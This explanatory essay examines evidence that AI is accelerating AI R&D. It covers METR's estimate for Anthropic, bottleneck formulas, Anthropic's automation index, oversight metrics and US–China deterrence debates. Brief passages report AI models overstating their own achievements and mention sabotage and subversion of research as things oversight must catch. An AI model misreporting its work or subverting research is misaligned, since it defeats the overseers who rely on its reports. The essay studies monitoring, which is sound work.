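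The audiences also differed. Reporting rapid acceleration in a safety report would raise questions about whether the company's safeguards were adequate, while reporting it in the financial press helps to justify spending. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis" in remarks reported by The Next Web, and admitted that current revenue could not justify the expense. The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on a measured trend, although Google DeepMind was assessing itself in both.

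### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate for Anthropic came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mainly for data analysis.

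The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

Acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

METR calculated a ratio of 1.9 from Anthropic's data, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A score that rose by 10 points a year and then by 19 would give the same ratio. After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

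Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Adding more unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation from public scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

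Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

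*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check this finding. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's announcement, because METR was unpaid, saw the internal data and published its doubts along with its estimate.

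### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the result.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models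 also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have gained from the same training technique a year later.

This account fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, since OpenAI's faster pace would already be part of the earlier period. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered at the start. But METR attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, and its reasons are redacted, so the disagreement can't be settled from the public record.

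Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects on different grounds. Laboratories need computing power for experiments as well as for training the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when this extra computing power is treated as a separate cause.

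Redwood Research's formula for the pace of research shows why. It gives staff speed an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45, so if both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's contribution to labour. But the extra computers might have been much less useful without AI to run experiments on them, so the division is partly an accounting choice. The division matters more for policy, because if research depends on those computers, limiting them would slow research even where AI did all the work.

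### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
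- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly. In April, it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

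METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in a further amendment to its registration statement that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

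Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time METR published it. Part of the disagreement may be about how to combine the two conditions. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. This could be judged to fall short of two, but it meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling.

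Counting expected progress makes sense in a policy meant to give early warning, because observed progress becomes clear only after some months. It also makes the declaration harder to check, because an evaluator can recalculate a past trend from the data but can only judge whether a forecast was reasonable.

### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, the rule that the unchanged parts of a process limit its pace, can be written as a formula for coding:

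S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that coding took before AI, s is how many times faster coding has become, and S is the speed-up of the whole project.

If a 100-day project includes 30 days of coding, making coding ten times faster cuts those 30 days to 3. The project then takes 70 + 3 = 73 days, a speed-up of 100 ÷ 73, or 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.43.

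| Coding's share of project time | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instantaneous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Once coding takes only 3 of the 73 days, speeding it up further can save at most 3 days. Cutting the other 70 days of work by a tenth would save 7.

This could explain why Google DeepMind sees no significant acceleration even though AI writes most of its code. If its researchers worked 1.37 times as fast with the same computing power, overall AI progress would be only about 13% faster under Redwood Research's formulas. A change that small would be hard to detect in an index based on a modest number of models, particularly if ideas were also getting harder to find.

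The share of code written by AI doesn't appear in the formula. If AI writes all the code but engineers spend most of the time they save on checking and correcting it, the share is 100% but s may be barely above 1.

The value of s is hard to measure, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, which used tools that are now long out of date, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50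 an hour, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

Researchers can estimate s with less effort from records of coding sessions. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These estimates cover only tasks that staff gave to Claude Code, so using 13 as the speed-up for all coding would exaggerate the effect on a project.

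### When the work changes

The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. Code output could then grow no faster than the number of finished projects. If coding took half of a researcher's time, code output could at most double, even if coding became instantaneous. Anthropic's eightfold growth in merged code per engineer therefore means that people are doing a different mix of work.

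Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, allows for this with another model, in which extra code has some value even if the amount of other work stays the same:

Speed-up of staff output = (growth in code output)^(coding's share of time)

If coding took half the time, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa also tried versions in which code was a better or worse substitute for other work. The result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. He notes that this stability is a mathematical coincidence, because the assumptions happen to matter least when output has grown by about 7.4 times. Anthropic's later figure of 45 times is far from that point, so the same range of assumptions gives anything from about 3.7 to 12.

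In the model, a new line is also worth as much as an old one. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in lines is a 4.4-fold increase in tasks. When Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, the gain in staff output fell to a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08. Low-value code, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, would lower the gain further. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

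METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed both the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The answers are still self-reported, but the distinction matters because a researcher who finishes ten minor analyses in the time one used to take has gained a lot of speed and perhaps very little value.

A researcher can also run several projects at once, which the formula leaves out because it measures the time one project takes. Suppose the 100 days consist of 30 days of coding, 40 of thinking and reading, and 30 of waiting for experiments. If coding becomes ten times faster, a single project takes 73 days. But the researcher is busy for only 43 of them, down from 70, and can work on other projects while she waits. Over a year she can finish 70 ÷ 43, or 1.63, times as many projects as before.

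Those projects also need 1.63 times as much computing power. If her laboratory can't provide it, experiments have to wait and the gain shrinks, however fast the agents write code. Limits on computing power may partly explain why the two laboratories report different speed-ups, but neither has published enough about its experiments to show whether they do. Google DeepMind credited computing power for Argon's unusually high score, and the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration is partly about how much computing power its researchers gained.

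### What doubled progress would require

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Redwood Research assumes that better methods account for two thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. If so, and if training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress (1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

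Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better methods. With the same computing power, doubling the speed of research would then require labour to be four times as fast, and tripling it would require labour to be nine times as fast. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find as progress accelerates, she estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers would have to do everything about ten times as fast, including thinking and reading.

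Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's figure, but METR's trial gives reason to distrust such impressions. Few specialists had expected a gain that large. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 90% of the work that used to take up researchers' time. Coding probably did not take up that much. So if Cotra is right, AI at Anthropic must also be speeding up work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, or the company must have reorganised its research around what agents can do. If AI still helps mainly with code, more of the acceleration probably comes from extra computing power or from training techniques that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

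## Anthropic's automation index: AI writes 90% of the code and leads 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude carries out. The index includes work that code share leaves out, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. It appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Only days earlier, Amodei had called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company described its methods so that other laboratories could take the same measurements.

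### Six levels of automation

Anthropic took its scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a June 2026 paper by Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI. They wanted a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, with a rating of how far AI had automated each one. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes about 1,000 occupations in this way, but Epoch AI considers its tasks much too broad for tracking AI research.

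| Level | Who does the work |
| --- | --- |
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with AI's assistance, which is greater at AL2 |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction, while people supervise |
| AL5, full autonomy | AI, without human intervention |

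An incident Anthropic described in June shows what AL4 can look like. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

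The same repair would have counted as AL3 if the engineer had told Claude which settings to test, read each result and decided what to try next. At AL5, Claude would have noticed the crashes and fixed them without being asked. Claude could have written all the code in each of these cases.

### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company grouped them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, including 378 in the finest categories, which average about 40 tasks each. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

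For August 2026, the index put 26% of the measured work at AL4, where Claude leads the work, up from less than 1% in February. None was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still made the decisions.

Other data from Anthropic make a large rise plausible. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, and people can leave a task to Claude only if they don't have to keep correcting it. But a Claude model judged those sessions too, so this is not independent confirmation.

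### How 90% and 26% fit together

Code share measures how much of the code AI wrote, while the index is based on who directed the task. When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, people stop making the intermediate decisions, but code share may barely change if Claude was already writing nearly all the code.

Suppose a company has 100 research tasks that each produce the same amount of code, and that Claude writes 95% of the code in tasks at AL3 or AL4 and 40% in the others.

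| Tasks at AL4 | Tasks at AL3 | Tasks below AL3 | Work that Claude leads | Code share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 1% | 90% |
| 26 | 65 | 9 | 26% | 90% |
| 91 | 0 | 9 | 91% | 90% |

The company could let AI direct nine tenths of its research without changing its code share. Anthropic's actual code share rose in 2026, but it was already above 80% in May and could gain at most 20 points after that. Claude led almost none of the work in February and 26% in August, so that share could still rise by 74 points.

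If the share of code written by AI rises from 90% to 99%, the remainder falls from a tenth of the code to a hundredth. This tenfold drop would be a good reason to keep tracking the last few points if people had typed all of the remainder, which is unlikely at Anthropic.

### Claude as judge of Claude's work

One Claude model gathers the evidence for the index and another assigns the levels, so both may make the same mistakes. The second model might credit Claude with leading work that a person steered in conversation. It might also miss Claude's part in a task if the engineer left that out of their notes.

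The February result is some evidence against the worry that the judge simply overrates Claude. Suppose half of the work in February was really at AL3, and the judge wrongly rated a tenth of it as AL4. The index would then have shown Claude leading at least 5% of the work, but the published figure was under 1%. For the figure to stay below 1%, the judge could have wrongly promoted no more than about 2% of AL3 work, and the same error rate in August would account for less than two of the 26 points. So if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant bias can't explain much of the rise.

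A growing bias could explain more of it. As agents do more of the work, they write more of the records, so the judge increasingly reads Claude's own account of who did what. Such accounts aren't always accurate. In Epoch AI's experiment with training methods, both models overstated what they had achieved.

Anthropic could ask its staff to rate the same tasks, but it would have to interpret their answers carefully. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Staff who rated a random sample of specific tasks, without knowing the judge's verdict, would avoid some of these problems.

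An outside judge would be a better check. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a post for the Korean PyTorch community, outside verification of the index requires a common method and a third party or another company's model to check the judge. If GPT-6.2 Astra were given the same records and also rated about a quarter of the work as led by Claude, bias toward the Claude family would be an unlikely explanation. The records could still lead both models to the same errors.

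### Missing records and movable categories

Those records probably cover AI's work more fully than people's. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. Two researchers who agree over lunch to abandon a line of research may leave no record of the decision. If many decisions like this are missing from the 15,000 tasks, Claude's share of the work will look too large.

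The result also depends on how Anthropic divides up the work. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted categories and Claude leads two of them, or 20%. If someone splits one of those two into four narrower categories, Claude leads five out of 13, or 38%, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

Weighting the categories by the hours that people spend on them would prevent this but introduce another distortion. If Claude takes over a task that used to take a person ten hours a week and now needs only one hour of supervision, the task loses nine tenths of its weight just as AI begins to lead it. Weights from an earlier year would avoid that problem, but they might describe a mix of work that the company no longer does.

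Important but rare decisions are hard to represent under any of these schemes. With equal weights, each of the 378 finest categories would make up about 0.26% of the total. Letting Claude decide when to launch a large training run would therefore raise the index by about a quarter of a point, the same as letting it format graphs. Anyone worried about people losing control of research would want the ratings for particular categories as well as the total.

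The index can also rise because AI takes on new work. A reader of Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks and then takes on 50 more that nobody would have done otherwise, it leads 76 of 150. The index rises from 26% to 51%, yet people still do everything they did before. That judgment is too harsh for an index with a fixed list of tasks, which would not count the 50 additions. But a fixed list gradually goes out of date, and whenever Anthropic changed the list, it would have to publish the old and new versions side by side.

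### What embedded evaluators could settle

Anthropic expects these measurements to change if companies coordinate on the pace of frontier development. Safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in one week of July, but Anthropic warns against treating that share as a measure of its whole safety effort. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家 reports.

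Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the index. The evaluators could address most of the doubts about self-rating by drawing a fresh sample of tasks, checking it against the original records and running a different judge. They could also interview people about decisions that nobody wrote down.

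Readers outside the company would still have to take much on trust. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions to its assessment without revealing what they concealed. Task records would be at least as sensitive, because a list of 15,000 research tasks shows what a laboratory is working on. Evaluators might therefore confirm the 26% but be unable to publish an example of work that Claude led.

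Even with honest evaluators, if each company defined its own categories and used its own model as the judge, the companies' percentages would be no easier to compare than their code shares.

### Fourteen alternatives

Six months before Anthropic's index, Chan and colleagues proposed a wider set of fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They sort the metrics by how a company would collect the data, and do not include the share of code written by AI.

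| Source of data | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments | AI's performance on AI R&D tests; the same tests for AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output under different levels of oversight; incidents in which AI subverted real research |
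| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of R&D spending; actions that AI may take with or without human approval |

These metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the quality of oversight. In a summary of the paper, Chan and colleagues explain that test scores are not enough because models can quickly reach the top of a benchmark, even one designed to prevent this, and because scores don't show how much work a company has automated.

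The organisational metrics are fairly easy to collect but hard to interpret. A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on researchers has a computing share of 80%. If that share rises to 90%, AI may have replaced researchers, or the company may only have bought more chips for a larger training run. A drop in researcher numbers could mean more automation, but automation might also lead a company to hire more researchers, because agents make each one more productive.

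Data on high-stakes decisions would come closer to covering what Anthropic's index leaves out. Chan and colleagues suggest a survey each time a company makes such a decision, for example about its research agenda, a training run or the release of a model. This would measure these rare decisions separately, so that 15,000 ordinary tasks couldn't obscure them. But someone would first have to identify which decisions carry high stakes, and the answers would again come from the company's own staff.

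They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide results published. Companies could report AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how computing power is used, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Confidential reports could contain more detail than companies would publish, but the public would see less of this data than it now sees about code share.

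### Agent workdays and the limits of counting output

OpenAI has published a measure of the quantity of AI work as a ratio rather than a percentage. In November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The agents' share of all workdays would be 5.7 ÷ 6.7, or 85%. If agents' effort doubled, the ratio would double to 11.4, but the share would rise only to 92%. A ratio has no upper limit, so it can keep showing growth after a percentage has flattened out.

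However, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as an agent workday. Ten agents that try the same task in parallel may use ten workdays to produce one result. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a company counted all the time its sessions were open, and they were idle that often, 5.7 agent workdays would contain only about 1.1 days of activity. The ratio also doesn't show who chose the work.

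Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of AI R&D to agents into three parts: carrying out the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They judge that companies are close to fully delegating the first, citing the share of Anthropic's code written by AI, the 90% of Anthropic's work at AL3 or above, and OpenAI's agent workdays. Their proposed reporting standard therefore concentrates on review and decisions. Their argument implies that measures of how much AI produces have saturated or soon will, so they can't rise much further even if automation continues.

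| Measure | Latest value | Room to rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's code share | Over 90% | Under 10 points |
| Anthropic's work at AL3 or above | Over 90% | Under 10 points |
| Anthropic's work at AL4 or above | 26% | 74 points |
| Anthropic's work at AL5 | 0% | 100 points |
| OpenAI's agent workdays per human workday | 5.7 | No fixed limit |

Anthropic's code share can't show much further automation because it is already near its maximum, and the same is true of the index's own figure for AL3 or above. The ratio of workdays has no maximum, but a rise from 5.7 to 50 might show only that agents had become cheaper to run. The share of work led by AI, now 26%, may not stay useful for long either. It grew by at least 25 points in six months, and at that pace it would pass 90% in late 2027, leaving only the figure for AL5 with much room to rise.

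Measures of human review can become less informative as they approach zero. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of agents' activity, or one transcript in a million. A drop from 50 transcripts a week to none would matter, but it would barely change that percentage.

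Pistillo and colleagues read too much into the 26% when they take it to mean that Anthropic is increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. Claude can lead the repair of a crashing training job without deciding anything about deployment. Later in the report, they say that decision-making is the least advanced of the three parts and that people still control consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. The move from AL3 to AL4 gives Claude more of the smaller choices within a task, which can add up to real influence over research, but it doesn't show that Claude sets the company's goals.

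AL5 would also be a late warning. In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it. The index could show nothing at AL5 even at the doubled pace of progress that METR later estimated.

### Reasons to keep counting code

Code share is still worth publishing alongside these measures. It takes far less effort to produce than the index, for which Claude had to judge who led each kind of work, and it has a longer history. Anthropic's figures start in the low single digits before February 2025, more than a year before Epoch AI proposed its automation scale, and Google's public figures go back to October 2024.

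The upward trend is real despite the changes in definition, because disputes about auto-generated files or edited drafts could not plausibly explain a rise from a few percent to more than 80%. A reader of Redwood Research's October 2025 post thought the measure was worth tracking both as evidence of how close research automation was and as a test of how much Anthropic exaggerates. Code share suits the second purpose well because a company's loose claims can later be compared with a count.

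The measure has also saturated only where AI already writes nearly all the code. If a laboratory moved from 20% to 60%, its code share would show that it was changing how it works, sooner and with less effort than a study of 15,000 tasks. At a company above 90%, a large fall would be more informative than a further rise, since it could mean that engineers had lost confidence in their agents or that management had restricted the agents' use.

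The records used to calculate code share can also help measure how often AI's output contains defects, a measure Chan and colleagues propose. This requires a company to tag which output came from AI and who reviewed it. If a company stopped attributing code because AI's share had reached 95%, it could no longer find out whether unreviewed AI code fails more often than code a person has checked.

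## What a public code-share claim tells a rival government

Outside evaluators may one day check Anthropic's index against its task records, but a foreign government can't ask for the same access. No agreement in force obliges an AI company to report its code share to another country. Chinese officials know that Claude makes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions because Anthropic published the figure, and American officials learn about Baidu or Tencent the same way. Intelligence agencies may find out more by spying. Companies choose what to disclose publicly, so the value of a public claim to a rival depends on why the company made it.

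### Why a rival might act on it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence in which a government's beliefs about a rival's AI research could lead it to attack. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might quickly develop weapons that its rivals couldn't counter, and might even undermine their nuclear deterrent. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. If every state faced that threat, it might deter them all from seeking sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

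Sabotage can range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that such attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because most laboratories have lax security.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead disrupts a rival's AI project as soon as it perceives an imminent threat, so a false belief about the rival's progress could be enough to start a conflict.

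Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", by which they mean "fully autonomous" AI R&D rather than research in which AI assists people. This would be AL5 on Anthropic's scale, and the company places none of its work at that level. Even a code share of 100% can't show that a rival has reached full autonomy, although a share that really is low would be good evidence that it hasn't.

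Several critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI progress well enough to make the threat work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warns of sudden advances that outsiders cannot observe. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations.

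Misreading a company's announcement could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, this kind of deterrence would depend only on the threat of ballistic attack. A government that made such a mistake would then have no mild way to respond.

### What the two governments have discussed

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, though mostly in general terms. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, with the risks of frontier models on the agenda. In September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the meeting had just taken place.

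After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so it doesn't have the meaning that Hendrycks and colleagues give it. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

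Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Their public positions were far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

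Neither government is known to have raised code share in any of these talks. Public accounts mention risks, incidents, human control and military decisions, but no measure of research automation. A claim of human control would not show how much of the work AI does, because a company could make that claim even if AI wrote every line of its code, as long as an engineer approved every change.

Anthropic said in June that a credible pause must specify its trigger, but the two governments have not publicly begun to negotiate one. The same document distinguishes between detecting that a rival is still training models and verifying that it has stopped, which is a higher standard. Anthropic thinks even detection is much harder than for other weapons and technologies, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. When officials can't see the training itself, they have more reason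 to study what the companies say about it.

### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that is just as easy to make whether it is true or false. It can still be useful. For example, a passer-by giving directions to the station could lie without penalty but has no reason to.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's own. Suppose a company's level of research automation could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the listener considers every level equally likely. The company wants the listener to believe the level is 10 points higher than it is. If the listener believed exact numbers, the company would add 10 points. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add 20, and soon the listener would learn nothing from the exact number.

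A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only "below 30" or "above 30", and the listener guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. The company wants the guess to be 10 points above the true share. A company at 20 wants a guess of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below 30". A company at 50 wants a guess of 60, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "above 30". A company at exactly 30 wants a guess of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

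The listener learns less as its interests and the speaker's move further apart. In this example, if the company wanted the listener to overestimate it by 25 points or more, no message would carry any information. Two governments that each fear the other's dominance may well have interests that far apart.

Code-share claims differ from this model because several percentages can be true at once. The imaginary team in the first section could truthfully announce 30%, 60% or 92%, depending on which code it counted. A spokesman who wants to impress investors will announce 92%, and a listener who knows his motive should treat that number as a ceiling, roughly the highest share he can defend. If he wanted the team to look harmless, he would announce 30%, and the listener should treat that as a floor.

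This rule is only a rough guide. Google's April 2025 figure, for example, was far below what its engineers' published formula would have supported. A ceiling on code share is also not a ceiling on research automation, since AI may help choose experiments too.

### Who gains from which number

A company courting investors gains from saying that AI writes a large share of its code. Anthropic also wants governments to take the risk of self-improving AI seriously, which gives it a second reason to publish a high figure. The Next Web observed that the company was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that the world might need an emergency brake. People usually believe a company that admits a fault in its product, because the admission hurts sales. Anthropic's figure is less convincing as an admission because it also advertises the product, although calling for a pause carries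 some risk for Anthropic, which would have to observe it.

States can have reasons to understate or overstate how automated their research is. A state that fears sabotage, or pressure to accept limits on its research, gains from looking less automated than it is. A state that wants to appear ahead of its rivals gains from a high number, which might attract customers for its AI, strengthen its position in negotiations or persuade a rival that the race is lost. The same state might want to appear both strong in business and harmless in research. It could then announce that AI writes nearly all its code but that its engineers make every important decision.

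Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's research is highly automated, meaning that AI leads most of it. After a statement, the chance becomes:

New belief = (0.2 × A) ÷ (0.2 × A + 0.8 × B)

A is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the research were highly automated, and B is the probability if it weren't. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they reflect each speaker's motives.

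| Speaker | Statement | A | B | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company courting investors, or state that wants to look ahead | "AI writes almost all our code" | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Company courting investors, or state that wants to look ahead | "AI writes little of our code" | 5% | 20% | 6% |
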